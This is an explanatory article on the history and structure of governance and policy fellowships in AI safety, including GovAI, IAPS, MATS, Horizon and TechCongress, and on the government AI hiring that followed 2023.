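# The rise of governance and policy tracks in AI safety fellowships

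## What governance and policy tracks train people to do

AI safety fellowships are training programs for people who want to help prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Many train researchers who study AI models. Governance and policy tracks train people to study the rules for AI, draft them, or join the government offices that make them.

The two fields behind these programs are AI safety and AI governance. AI safety, in the narrow sense, is technical research that tries to make AI systems themselves behave safely: finding out why a model deceives its users, say, and training it so that it stops. AI governance is the study and making of the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that shape how people build and use AI. (Many people also use "AI safety" loosely for both fields together, which is how an AI safety fellowship comes to have a policy track at all.)

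### Why a safety field wants people in government

The case for rules starts with incentives, because a company that makes its model more capable is rewarded quickly, while the risks are uncertain and distant, and fall mostly on other people. Coefficient Giving (2025), a philanthropic organization and the field's main funder, concludes that competing companies will spend too little on safety. If that is right, inventing good safety techniques is not enough, because somebody also has to give companies a reason to use them and check that they do. MATS, a Berkeley research fellowship best known for technical training, gives a related reason for its policy track, saying that many of the hardest problems "are no longer purely technical" and depend on regulatory design, coordination between countries and what governments can carry out.

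*AI policy in the US government*, by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, gives three reasons to work inside a government rather than write papers for it from outside. Good ideas are often easier to find than people who can put them into effect by drafting language that holds up and getting it past several agencies. Chances to pass a policy come and go quickly, so it helps to already work in government. And senior officials rely on staff who know the subject, which gives even fairly junior people some influence. The article also uses the opioid epidemic to show how AI could change faster than the laws meant to address it. Congress passed major laws aimed mainly at prescriptions, but deaths kept rising for years because the increase came from illegally made fentanyl.

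Governments also struggle to hire these people without help. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that fewer than 1% of AI PhD graduates enter government, and attributes this to slow hiring and pay far below private-sector rates. Founders Pledge is recommending a placement program to donors, so it has an incentive to emphasize these obstacles, but the pay gap at least is hard to dispute.

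80,000 Hours also warns that a bad policy is much harder to reverse than a bad think-tank report. A well-meaning official could tie AI safety to one political camp, give the false impression that the risks are being managed, or hold back technology that would have done a lot of good. The resulting advice is to build expertise and get training before taking on that sort of influence, which is roughly what these programs offer.

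### Three kinds of program

An entry program is any structured course, fellowship or placement that brings newcomers into AI safety or AI governance. Some are short, such as the six-day, full-time governance course run by the training organization BlueDot Impact. Larger programs take months, and they differ most in who decides what the fellow works on.

In a research fellowship, the fellow does a supervised research or policy project over several months, usually for a stipend. A typical example is the *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank. Its fellows spend two weeks exploring the field before choosing their own question with a supervisor's input. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, gives its fellows less freedom. According to its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, most fellows join their mentor's existing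 work, and only a few pursue independent proposals.

Both think tanks' research fellowships also include an Applied Track for people who don't want to be researchers. Applied Track fellows at GovAI work on projects proposed by GovAI or its partner organizations, which have included the UK AI Security Institute. An AI safety or security institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models; the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. GovAI offers the track because it considers operations and communications staff, program managers and people who deal with policymakers to be among the hires the field most wants.

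A placement fellowship selects, trains and pays people to work in a government office or think tank (the host office). The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, runs a prominent American one that covers AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints Horizon's call for applicants, which describes an unusual arrangement. After some training and a matching process, Horizon pays the fellow, while the host office supervises and directs all of the fellow's work.

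A governance stream is a group of mentors and fellows working on policy or governance inside a program that also trains technical researchers. At MATS, applicants choose a broad track and then particular mentors' streams within it. Some mentors assign a project, while others want applicants to refine a proposal from a list or bring their own.

| | Research fellowship | Placement fellowship | Governance stream |
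|---|---|---|---|
| Example | GovAI in Washington; IAPS | Horizon, from the call at Binghamton University | MATS |
| Who applies | Newcomers and mid-career professionals; technical expertise is optional | People who know a technology well; policy experience is optional | People from policy, law, social science or computing who reason and write clearly |
| Length | Three months | Six months for junior fellows, twelve for others, with a possible second term | Ten to twelve weeks, with a possible extension |
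| Who pays | The think tank: a stipend of $18,000 to $24,000 | Horizon: a salary of $78,000 to over $190,000 a year | The program: a stipend |
| What the fellow produces | A report, article or op-ed; on an applied track, perhaps a workshop or memo | Whatever the host office needs | A policy memo, regulatory comment, technical specification or paper |
| Usual next job | Think tank, government or AI company | Policy or government | AI safety or security work |

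The bottom row is the least reliable. GovAI and IAPS list the kinds of places where their alumni work but give no numbers. Horizon claims in its call that over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles, but that figure includes biotechnology fellows and doesn't separate out jobs in AI. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security, but that figure covers all MATS fellows, including technical ones. These sources are all recruitment notices, and none compares fellows with similar applicants who didn't get in, so we can't tell how many fellows would have found such jobs anyway.

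### One engineer in three programs

A machine-learning engineer with five years' experience at a chip company might read about American export controls on advanced AI chips and wonder how anyone would know if a chip ended up somewhere the controls prohibit.

A hypothetical applicant to GovAI's fellowship in Washington sends in a written application, takes an automated reasoning test of about twenty minutes, completes a paid work test and then has an interview. If accepted, she starts with the broad topic of chip smuggling. After two weeks of reading and talking to people, she narrows it to a question she can answer in the time left, which is whether chips already on sale could report their own location reliably enough for a regulator. Her supervisor meets her every week, and other fellows critique her drafts. She leaves with new acquaintances in Washington and a white paper under her own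 name, which officials have no obligation to read. Her stipend is $21,000, equivalent to $84,000 a year, which may well be a pay cut.

Her year as a Horizon fellow would be very different. Five years of relevant experience should qualify her for the middle level, which pays $130,000 and allows placement in a federal agency; junior fellows can go only to think tanks. Suppose she is placed at the Department of Commerce, whose Bureau of Industry and Security administers the chip export controls. That is about as close to her question as she could get, but she would no longer choose what to work on. Her supervisor might ask her to check the technical wording of a draft rule, or explain to a lawyer why two chips with similar names perform differently. She might work on chip location in her second week or never. She may finish the year with nothing she can publish, but she would have a working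 knowledge of how a rule gets made and who can block it, which, as 80,000 Hours points out, people mostly learn on the job. Most federal jobs require US citizenship, so without it she would probably be looking at think tanks.

At MATS she could apply to a stream on compute governance, meaning policy that works through the chips and data centers AI depends on. One stream covers export controls and data-center inspections, where her old skills would be most useful. Her project might be a technical specification for an inspection, covering what the inspector measures, with what equipment, and how a cheating operator could get around it. The intended readers of such work include regulators, standards bodies, staff at AI safety institutes and the governance teams of AI companies. Other fellows in her cohort would be doing technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the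 goals their developers intend.

The technical route is the sequence of training and first jobs that leads to AI safety research, and the policy route is the one that leads to AI policy work. A person can take both. Severin Field, an engineer who worked on AI frameworks at Intel, completed MATS and then moved to the policy route by joining the IAPS fellowship, where he contributed to a report on democratic oversight of AI.

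### Technical AI governance

The imagined white paper and inspection specification both belong to technical AI governance, which is technical work that supports governance, such as evaluations, audits, or ways to verify that someone is complying with a rule or treaty. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) distinguishes it from AI safety by its aim. Safety research tries to improve the AI system directly, while technical AI governance helps people see where a rule is needed, choose between possible rules, or enforce existing ones.

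Checking a chip's location is a good first example. An export rule may allow a sale to one country and forbid it to another, but the seller no longer knows where the chip is once it ships. One proposed remedy is for a server at a known location to send the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored in its hardware, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within about 1,500 kilometers of the server. The owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The scheme fails if somebody extracts the key and puts it in another device, so Reuel and colleagues list tamper-resistant hardware as an open problem alongside chip location.

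The other example is the outside audit. Suppose a law sets a safety requirement for AI models, and a regulator wants independent evidence that a developer's model meets it. The developer doesn't want to hand over the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief could run a copy. The usual compromise is black-box access, in which the auditor sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs but can't look inside. Ruling out a dangerous capability this way is technically hard, because a model that fails a task a hundred times might succeed when someone words the request more cleverly. Better black-box tests would make audits more thorough and the legal requirement easier to enforce.

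Neither project makes any model safer by itself. But the fields overlap, as Reuel and colleagues accept, because a test for dangerous abilities can show a developer what to fix and a regulator what to restrict. They also caution that many such tools are still hypothetical, and that hardware that lets a government monitor AI development could let it spy on people with legitimate uses for the same chips. Some of the hardest questions, such as which countries get a say in international rules, probably have no technical answer.

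### Who pays for the programs

Fellows generally pay nothing and receive a stipend or salary. Much of the funding comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its founding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving says it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security", and its grants have gone to both routes. Open Philanthropy's grant lists include almost $3 million to GovAI for general support, as well as grants to MATS and a European technology policy fellowship. The organization also ran its own placement fellowship and says the fellows worked full time for host organizations in Washington.

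Horizon's funding is harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of US tax filings, lists Good Ventures as the largest named donor, with $11.8 million of the $30.1 million in grants recorded over three years. The next two donors listed, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, manage charitable accounts for other donors, and the summary doesn't identify the people behind those gifts.

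## Governance research and the first policy placements, 2016 to 2022

Governance training began outside technical safety programs, in a university research group that took on junior researchers and in a Washington practice of lending outside experts to government offices for about a year. The two came together in 2021, when Open Philanthropy copied the Washington practice for people concerned about AI and biotechnology.

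### GovAI from Yale to independence

The political scientist Allan Dafoe founded GovAI at Yale University in 2016. GovAI describes itself as one of the first groups to study what AI progress would mean for policy. In 2018 it became an academic center at Oxford, inside the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large questions about humanity's long-run future. (Some accounts date GovAI from 2018 because they start with the Oxford center.)

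Dafoe's research agenda came out the same year, and GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025* still credits it with helping to define the field. It consisted mostly of questions, such as when a state should get involved in AI development and what legal tools it could use to control an AI company. It also asked how likely governments were to start treating AI research as a matter of national security, and how the companies would react. A graduate student could usefully spend three months on any of these questions, but they were much less useful to a congressional aide drafting a bill.

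GovAI was still small in 2020, with nine core researchers and another 21 affiliates and collaborators elsewhere. Its annual report for that year lists two major reports, 15 academic publications, and five op-eds and blog posts. One of the major reports proposed a "windfall clause", under which an AI developer would promise to give away a substantial part of its profits if they ever grew to an extremely large share of the world economy. Some of the work was closer to current policy. GovAI sent the European Commission recommendations on its AI white paper, and its researchers helped write a guide to the impact statements that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had begun to require. But most of the group's output, and the training that went with it, was academic.

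GovAI left Oxford in 2021 because Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at the AI company DeepMind. The university would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford center depended on his appointment. Its leaders had already been considering making it a nonprofit, with less administration and more freedom to try new activities. Ben Garfinkel, a member of the original Yale group, took over as director, and the relaunched organization planned to do more to bring people into the field.

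### How the seasonal fellowship works

By the time of the relaunch, GovAI was running a three-month fellowship twice a year, in summer and winter. The dates and pay below are from summer 2025 because GovAI describes the process for that round in detail, but the length and the emphasis on a research project go back to the earlier program.

Selection is much like that for GovAI's Washington fellowship, with the paid work test in January, interviews in February and decisions in March. GovAI requires no particular degree and invites people from fields such as history, law and computer science. It looks for clear and even-handed writing, useful expertise, and a sense of which research questions are worth pursuing. It also wants people who take criticism well and are comfortable admitting uncertainty.

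The fellows arrive in London in June and, like those in Washington, explore for a week or two before settling on a topic. Their supervisors are GovAI staff or affiliates. Without the affiliates, GovAI's team in 2020 would have been too small to supervise many newcomers. A research manager also helps each fellow decide whether to turn their findings into a long report, a journal article or a blog post.

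For the rest of the summer, fellows work full time on their projects and attend research seminars, work-in-progress meetings, and Q&A sessions with people already in the field. They also talk to GovAI's staff about what jobs to look for next. The 2025 fellows received £11,000 and help with travel costs.

GovAI accepts applications from anywhere in the world and can sponsor visas, which American placement programs generally can't do. But its fellows get little direct experience of how a government office makes decisions.

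### Technologists in Congress

TechCongress, a nonprofit, began placing technologists in congressional offices in 2016, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Its founder, Travis Moore, had spent six years as a congressional staffer and was legislative director for Representative Henry Waxman. He said in Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* that he had felt "increasingly underwater" as technology questions came up, and that experts were hard to find.

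Moore modeled his solution on the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's Health Policy Fellows program, which brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year. He wanted the same for technologists. When he tested the idea in 2013 and 2014, people in Washington mostly liked it, but people in the technology industry doubted that anyone would give up a high salary to work in a congressional office.

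The Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, first housed the program. In October 2015, the institute's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship* (2015) invited applications for three places, saying that Congress had no "pipeline for tech talent". New America's *TechCongress Announces First Class of Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2016) named two fellows, John Costello and JC Cannon, who began with orientation in January and then met congressional offices to find nine-month placements.

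Moore wanted people who could explain technology as well as build it. In an early interview with Technical.ly, he gave as one example describing bulk metadata to a member of Congress who had never logged in to Gmail. He would take both self-taught developers and experienced engineers, but they had to work well in a team.

Fellows did not always get to work on the subject that had drawn them to Washington. Victoria Houed applied in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection and ended up in the House Speaker's office, where she worked on a bill to extend broadband and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. She told Roll Call that committee seats, seniority and leadership positions turned out to matter more than good ideas.

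TechCongress grew with money from outside the AI safety world. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Building 21st Century Government with Technology Talent* (2021) records Knight Foundation grants of $1 million in 2018 and $2.25 million in 2022. Demand for fellows was also strong. Open Philanthropy noted, while designing its own program, that TechCongress had received seven placement offers for each fellow in 2020. A similar program at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had 100 offices interested in 30 congressional fellows in 2019. The offices did not have to pay these fellows, so the figures don't show how many would have hired an expert with their own money, but they did suggest that a new placement program would have no trouble finding hosts.

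### Open Philanthropy's trial fellowship

The idea for Open Philanthropy's program came from Remco Zwetsloot, a GovAI affiliate who had helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot recalls that while recruiting for CSET in 2019, he met people who knew the technology well but had no policy experience. Hiring them was risky, and teaching a policy person the basics of AI was often easier. He tried to advise the technical candidates but found very few programs to send them to.

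Open Philanthropy, already CSET's main funder, agreed to support a fellowship as a trial. Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and had none to house the project, so Open Philanthropy housed it. By his account, he ran it independently. The Technology Policy Fellowship opened for applications in summer 2021, with a deadline of September 15, and its first placements began in 2022.

Applicants chose among executive agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, but only the think-tank track was open to recent graduates. The plan for the agency and think-tank tracks was eight weeks of remote training, at about seven hours a week, and a weekend in Washington, so that people could keep their jobs while they trained. They then had two months to find a host. Staff helped them draw up a shortlist, coached them for interviews and introduced them to hiring managers, but finalists whom no host accepted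 had to leave the program. Congressional fellows spent six weeks in Washington, three in full-time training and three matching with offices.

*Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, the 2021 announcement, put personality and communication skills ahead of knowledge, on the grounds that a newcomer can quickly learn how congressional committees work but poor communication is harder to fix. The standard for technical expertise was also loose. For example, someone from a health-technology company could reasonably claim relevant experience.

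The program closely resembled TechCongress and the AAAS fellowships, as its staff acknowledged in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in August 2021. Apart from the think-tank track, the main difference was that Open Philanthropy especially wanted fellows who shared its concern with the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. In the announcement, it asked for "sufficient alignment" with its longtermist priorities. (Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future matter a great deal morally.) A year later, *Apply to the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* (2022) replaced that wording with alignment on "AI, biosecurity, and other global risks". The change may have broadened the criterion, or only described it in terms more applicants would understand.

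All 15 finalists in the first round found a host. The biographies that Open Philanthropy published show ten fellows working on AI and five on biosecurity, placed as follows:

| Host | AI fellows | Biosecurity fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Think tank | 7 | 3 |
| Executive agency | 1 | 2 |
| Congress | 2 | 0 |

The program was aimed at government careers, but it began with only three AI fellows in government. Lisa Einstein went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and Julia Pan went to a Senate subcommittee on space and science. Max Katz, a physicist who had worked at the chip company Nvidia, joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, where his work included supporting the Senate AI Caucus.

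Most of the ten had studied computing or physics at graduate level, but only two of their biographies mention earlier work at organizations concerned with AI's long-run risks. Hadrien Pouget had done machine-learning research at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Di Cooke had completed a research fellowship at GovAI before going to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which makes her an early example of someone using both kinds of governance program. Open Philanthropy's preference for people who shared its outlook evidently didn't limit the class to its own circles, although we can't tell from a biography what someone believes.

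Open Philanthropy put $2,869,940 into this first class, or about $191,000 per fellow, including the cost of running the program. The second round of Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* lengthened the part-time training to ten weeks and set standard stipends at $70,000 for junior fellows and $105,000 for the rest.

### The trial becomes Horizon

Open Philanthropy staff said in *AMA* that if the fellowship did not return, the most likely reason would be a lack of staff and contractors for such time-intensive work. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the plan had always been to set up a separate organization with several funders, and that the first round showed enough interest from hosts and applicants to justify one.

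That organization was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Zwetsloot co-founded in 2022 with launch grants from Open Philanthropy. Horizon took over the fellowship, and Open Philanthropy eventually stopped running its own. The second class had 20 fellows. In an announcement reproduced in *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, Horizon counts the 15 people placed in 2022 as its first cohort, so its early record includes a class that Open Philanthropy selected.

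Horizon kept the pay levels that Open Philanthropy had set for the second round. Zwetsloot said the pay should be high enough for people to afford the year, but not so high that it attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. The fellowship was supposed to lead to a public-service career, and a fellow who went straight back to a technology company would have provided only temporary advice at a high cost.

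### What technical trainees could learn about policy

Technical entry programs played only a small part in this. Technical trainees who became curious about policy could find talks and reading, including an online governance course that later became part of BlueDot Impact. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, ran a speaker series on US policy careers in summer 2022. Open Philanthropy recommended the series in *Apply to the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* because it had a session on each of the fellowship's tracks: think tanks, Congress and the executive branch.

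An engineer could learn from a talk what a committee staffer does, but had to apply to a separate governance program to get a supervisor, a policy project or a position in a Senate office. Placement programs did most of the recruiting, looking for technical people whom policy employers were reluctant to hire without policy training.

### Was it too early for policy work?

In 2021 there were few agreed proposals for AI laws, so it was reasonable to ask what newcomers would do in Washington and whether they should go at all.

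The main argument for placing people early was that they take a long time to become useful. Open Philanthropy expected much of the fellowship's value to come from people who later spent part of their careers in the US government, so the benefits of the first placement might come many years later. Zwetsloot's experience at CSET also supports starting early. If employers won't take a technical expert who has never worked in policy, a field that waits until it knows what laws it wants will have nobody in a position to work on them. *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* adds that even fellows who disliked government would learn how policy gets made, and could act as "translators" between technical and policy people in later jobs.

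The first reason for caution about proposing laws was how little anyone knew about the problem. Dafoe argued in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020) that the field was "highly uncertain of the technical and geopolitical nature of the problem", a passage cited in GovAI's annual report. If you don't know whether the main danger will come from an accident, a criminal or a contest between states, you can't be confident that a given law will help.

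Policy advice might also do harm, and two papers in GovAI's 2020 report suggest how. Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe studied what makes an asset "strategic", meaning important enough to deserve attention at the highest levels of a state. They hoped to steer policymakers away from unhelpful industrial rivalry, but a well-meaning adviser could easily encourage it by convincing a government that AI is enormously important. Toby Shevlane and Dafoe looked at whether publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse it. In computer security, disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders, but they argued that one can't assume the same of AI research. So a sensible rule from computer security could be wrong for AI policy. 80,000 Hours later emphasized a further problem, that a bad policy is difficult to reverse.

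Dafoe thought the field should build up diverse expertise rather than wait, because nobody could tell which kinds it would need. That is a good argument for research fellowships, and arguably for placements too, since knowing how an agency works is useful under many theories of what AI will do. The uncertainty is a much stronger argument against campaigning for a particular law than against learning how laws get made.

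A placement doesn't completely separate learning about policy from influencing it. Congressional fellows may draft legislation and build coalitions, and can influence a bill while they are still learning. Junior think-tank staff mostly assist with other people's research and help run events, so they have fewer chances to do harm or good. Seven of the ten AI fellows in the 2022 class were in think tanks, which made the class a fairly cautious experiment, whether or not anyone planned it that way.

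## Governments start hiring and placement fellowships grow, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and over the next two years the American and British governments and the European Union sought people who understood systems like it. Sometimes they set up new offices and hired staff directly, and sometimes they took fellows paid by others. Placement programs also grew during this period, but government demand contributed less to their growth than the timing suggests. Horizon already had launch funding and a second class on the way before most of the events below.

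### The Senate's AI forums

Between September and December 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young hosted nine private "AI Insight Forums". Company executives, academics, union leaders and civil-rights advocates briefed senators on subjects including elections, copyright, national security and catastrophic risk.

The forums created more work for Senate staff without adding jobs to handle it. After a senator has heard twenty experts disagree about whether AI companies should need a license, someone on the staff still has to work out what a license would cover and draft the bill. The four senators' roadmap, the AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), encouraged Senate committees to keep seeking advice from outside experts. For a committee without an AI specialist, the cheapest way to get one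 was to take a fellow.

Heinrich's office had already done this. Max Katz, the physicist from Nvidia, joined it in summer 2022 as one of the first fellows of Open Philanthropy, which listed his portfolio as technology and energy. Nobody planning that placement could have known that Heinrich would help run the Senate's main inquiry into AI a year later. The timing is a point in favor of placing people early, although it doesn't show what difference Katz made.

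Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and the university's ethics center also acted before the forums, starting a ten-week summer placement for graduate students in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy* explains that the founders worried that the people who knew most about the technology were often absent when officials discussed policy. Stanford University's *Tech Ethics & Policy Summer Fellowships* describes full funding for 10 to 15 students, with a $10,000 stipend, housing and airfare. The 2023 hosts included the Senate committees on appropriations and on homeland security, the White House budget office, and think tanks such as Brookings and the American Enterprise Institute.

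Some technology placements in Congress still focused on issues other than AI. TechCongress placed its next class of fellows in January 2024, just after the last forum. According to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2024), Reggie Darby joined Senator Bill Cassidy's office to work on technology, veterans' affairs, and privacy and cybersecurity in healthcare.

### The executive order and its call for staff

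President Biden signed the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence on October 30, 2023. It required companies training the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. It also gave agencies a long list of tasks with deadlines, and the government needed people to write guidance on testing models, assess threats, and advise agencies on which uses of AI were acceptable.

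The order therefore had a section on hiring. Major agencies had to appoint a chief AI officer, a new task force was to speed up recruitment, and the federal personnel office had to look at ways around the normal hiring process. The White House called the campaign the National AI Talent Surge and by late July 2024 claimed more than 200 hires. Even so, White House officials cited in *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) called workforce problems one of the biggest barriers to carrying out the order.

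Most of these jobs had little to do with catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so they were not AI safety jobs in the sense used by the field's training programs. An agency might want someone to build a tool that answers benefit claims, or to check whether a vendor's software discriminates. Both are useful, and the second is certainly AI governance.

The US Digital Corps, a federal fellowship for early-career technologists run by the General Services Administration (GSA), shows how large this general demand was. In August 2024, it welcomed 70 new fellows, with more than 40 assigned to AI-related projects in response to the talent surge (GSA, 2024). Over 2,000 people had applied, or more than 28 for each place, so the government had little trouble attracting junior technologists once it offered them a clear way to join.

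### Two programs made for the order

The Presidential Innovation Fellows program, which began in 2012, is for more senior people. It brings technologists from the private sector into agencies for a year to advise senior officials. The executive order named it as an existing source of AI talent, and GSA responded by adding a class. GSA's *New cohorts of Presidential Innovation Fellows will focus on high-impact priorities, AI* announced the usual broad class in March 2024, with 21 fellows at 14 agencies, and a second class planned for that summer that would work only on AI. The program had never launched two classes in one year before.

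The AI class had 11 fellows at eight agencies. GSA sent Anjali Patel to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, James Pavur to the State Department and Arushi Saxena to the White House budget office. Others went to the departments of Justice, Defense and Energy, the housing finance regulator, and the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. Government Executive's *GSA announces 11 new Presidential Innovation Fellows to focus on AI* (2024) describes the Energy Department's project to build AI tools that would speed up permits for clean-energy facilities.

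Government Technology's *General Services Administration Launches AI-Focused Cohort* describes another example, a project that uses AI to improve access to justice. Both projects are about using AI well inside government, so although the class was a direct result of the order, we shouldn't count all 11 as newcomers to AI safety. It did offer a way into policy for some. Olivia Zhu, a former fellow from the technology industry, had become assistant director for AI policy in the White House science office by 2024.

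The other new program was much closer to the safety field. In 2024, TechCongress announced a one-time AI Safety Fellowship that would place technologists in executive agencies for 12 months at $190,000 a year, about 80% more than Horizon was paying its regular fellows at the time. TechCongress also wanted more experienced people, with good communication skills and at least seven years of work or postgraduate study in AI or another relevant field, though it said successful candidates might not meet every requirement.

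TechCongress' *AI Safety Fellowship* lists work that followed closely from the order. A fellow might:

- prepare threat assessments with experts elsewhere in government;
- advise on red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses;
- help design automated tests of what a model can do;
- turn technical findings into guidance for companies and other agencies.

TechCongress planned to place "several" fellows, starting in August or September 2024. While recruiting, it named the departments of Commerce, State, Energy and Homeland Security as possible hosts, and it would choose each fellow's agency when it made the offer.

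TechCongress had never before placed anyone in the executive branch and said it wouldn't run the program again. It wanted to show agencies that AI safety staff were worth paying for. It had tried something similar in 2020 with a fellowship to help Congress work online during the pandemic, after which the House set up and paid for its own digital service. By that standard, the AI fellowship would succeed if agencies created permanent posts. But President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, less than halfway through the fellows' planned year.

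TechCongress later renamed its AI Safety Fellowship the *AI Security Fellowship*. The program's description stayed nearly the same, with "security" replacing "safety" almost everywhere. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

### Britain and America set up safety institutes

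The British government did more than any other at this stage to hire AI safety researchers. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. The government renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute, around the time of his international summit at Bletchley Park.

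The new body would test advanced models itself, so it needed people with several kinds of expertise. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, for example, requires a biologist to define what would count as real help, a machine-learning researcher to get the best performance out of the model, and an engineer to run the test many times. It also requires someone who can explain the result to a minister without overstating it. These are the skills of technical AI governance, and in 2023 very few people had used them in a government job.

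The institute recruited from AI companies and universities and could offer its technical staff more than ordinary civil-service pay. Yarin Gal came from Oxford to help lead the research. Jade Leung, who had worked at GovAI and then on governance at OpenAI, joined in autumn 2023 and later became the institute's chief technology officer. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff.

This gave technical trainees a government job they could apply for directly. An engineer who could build good tests did not need a nonprofit to pay her salary or persuade a manager to take her, even if she had never written a policy memo. Governance training still helped with other work, such as deciding which dangers to test for and negotiating access to unreleased models.

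The US institute began at almost the same time but had less independence and money. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has long set technical standards for industry. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became director in February 2024. In April the department appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, as head of AI safety. It also hired Rob Reich, who helped lead Stanford's fellowship, as a senior adviser.

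The American institute could also borrow people from the rest of the government. In November 2024, it formed a taskforce to test AI for national-security risks, with members from Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health (Department of Energy, 2024). The government already employed people who understood weapons or disease, but it had too few who could connect that knowledge to AI models. A placement fellow with a technical background could help, but an agency could also teach some AI to a weapons expert it already employed.

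### The EU AI Act and the European fellowship

Europe's demand came from the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the law came into force on August 1, 2024. It sets rules according to how an AI system is used, with additional duties for companies that make general-purpose models.

To enforce the EU AI Act, the European Commission set up an AI Office to supervise general-purpose models and planned to staff it with more than 140 people, including technology specialists, lawyers, economists and policy officers. Each member country also needs its own authorities for most other uses of AI. The Act requires those authorities to have enough permanent staff, with expertise covering AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. Few people would know all of that, so a typical authority would need both lawyers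 and engineers.

Training for Good, a nonprofit that ran career programs, started the EU Tech Policy Fellowship in 2022, before the Act was final. The Talos Network later took it over. Fellows studied part-time online for about eight weeks and went to Brussels for training and meetings. Some then took paid placements of several months, usually at a think tank, while others got help applying for policy jobs.

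The European model had to be a little different from Horizon's. Europe has no close equivalent of the American tradition of nonprofits supplying legislators with full-time experts for a year, and the Commission has its own recruitment and traineeship systems. A placement at a Brussels think tank gave newcomers some experience and contacts, but they still had to get through those systems to work on enforcement.

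The early start also complicates a simple account of cause and effect. A fellowship founded in 2022 could not have been a response to the final 2024 law, but it was already clear that a large AI law was coming and that somebody would have to carry it out. In Europe, expected government demand was influencing plans before the government had any jobs to offer.

### From application to placement at Horizon

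Horizon selects and trains people before it knows where they will work. The process takes most of a year. Its main steps have hardly changed since 2023, though the pay has gone up.

Applicants for Horizon's 2027 class chose between executive branch, Congress and think tank tracks in August 2026. Horizon selects among them using a written application, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. According to Binghamton University's copy of the call, Horizon wants evidence that applicants know a technology well, which can come from a job, courses, published policy writing or serious independent study. Horizon plans to make most of its offers by the end of November.

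Part-time training starts in January and runs for about ten weeks. It is mostly remote, so students can apply before they graduate, as Rutgers University told its students in a notice. The course covers how the federal government works, policy analysis and writing memos for busy officials. Fellows hear from people who have worked in policy, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting dozens more.

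Matching follows in April and May. The fellows decide which offices to approach, and Horizon helps with introductions and interviews, as Open Philanthropy's staff did. The offices interview them much as they would other candidates and can turn them down. According to the call, most fellows get several offers and almost all find a place. That is a good record, though Horizon has already removed the weakest applicants and the offices get the fellows for free.

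Fellows usually start full-time work in the summer, when Horizon begins paying their salaries. In 2023, salaries were still at the levels Open Philanthropy had set. The 2027 terms add $17,000 towards benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington.

Horizon is part of the history of AI safety training, but much of its fellows' work was not about AI. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the fellow and host decide together what the fellow works on. Early subjects included audits of AI tools for fairness, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia. When asked for highlights from the first year, he picked a fellow who had helped run the health department's program of free Covid tests and masks.

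Fellows whose placements go well can often get a second year, and may spend it at a different organization. A fellow can start at a think tank, for example, and move to Congress after learning how Washington works. Horizon then helps fellows look for permanent policy jobs, and says most alumni find one.

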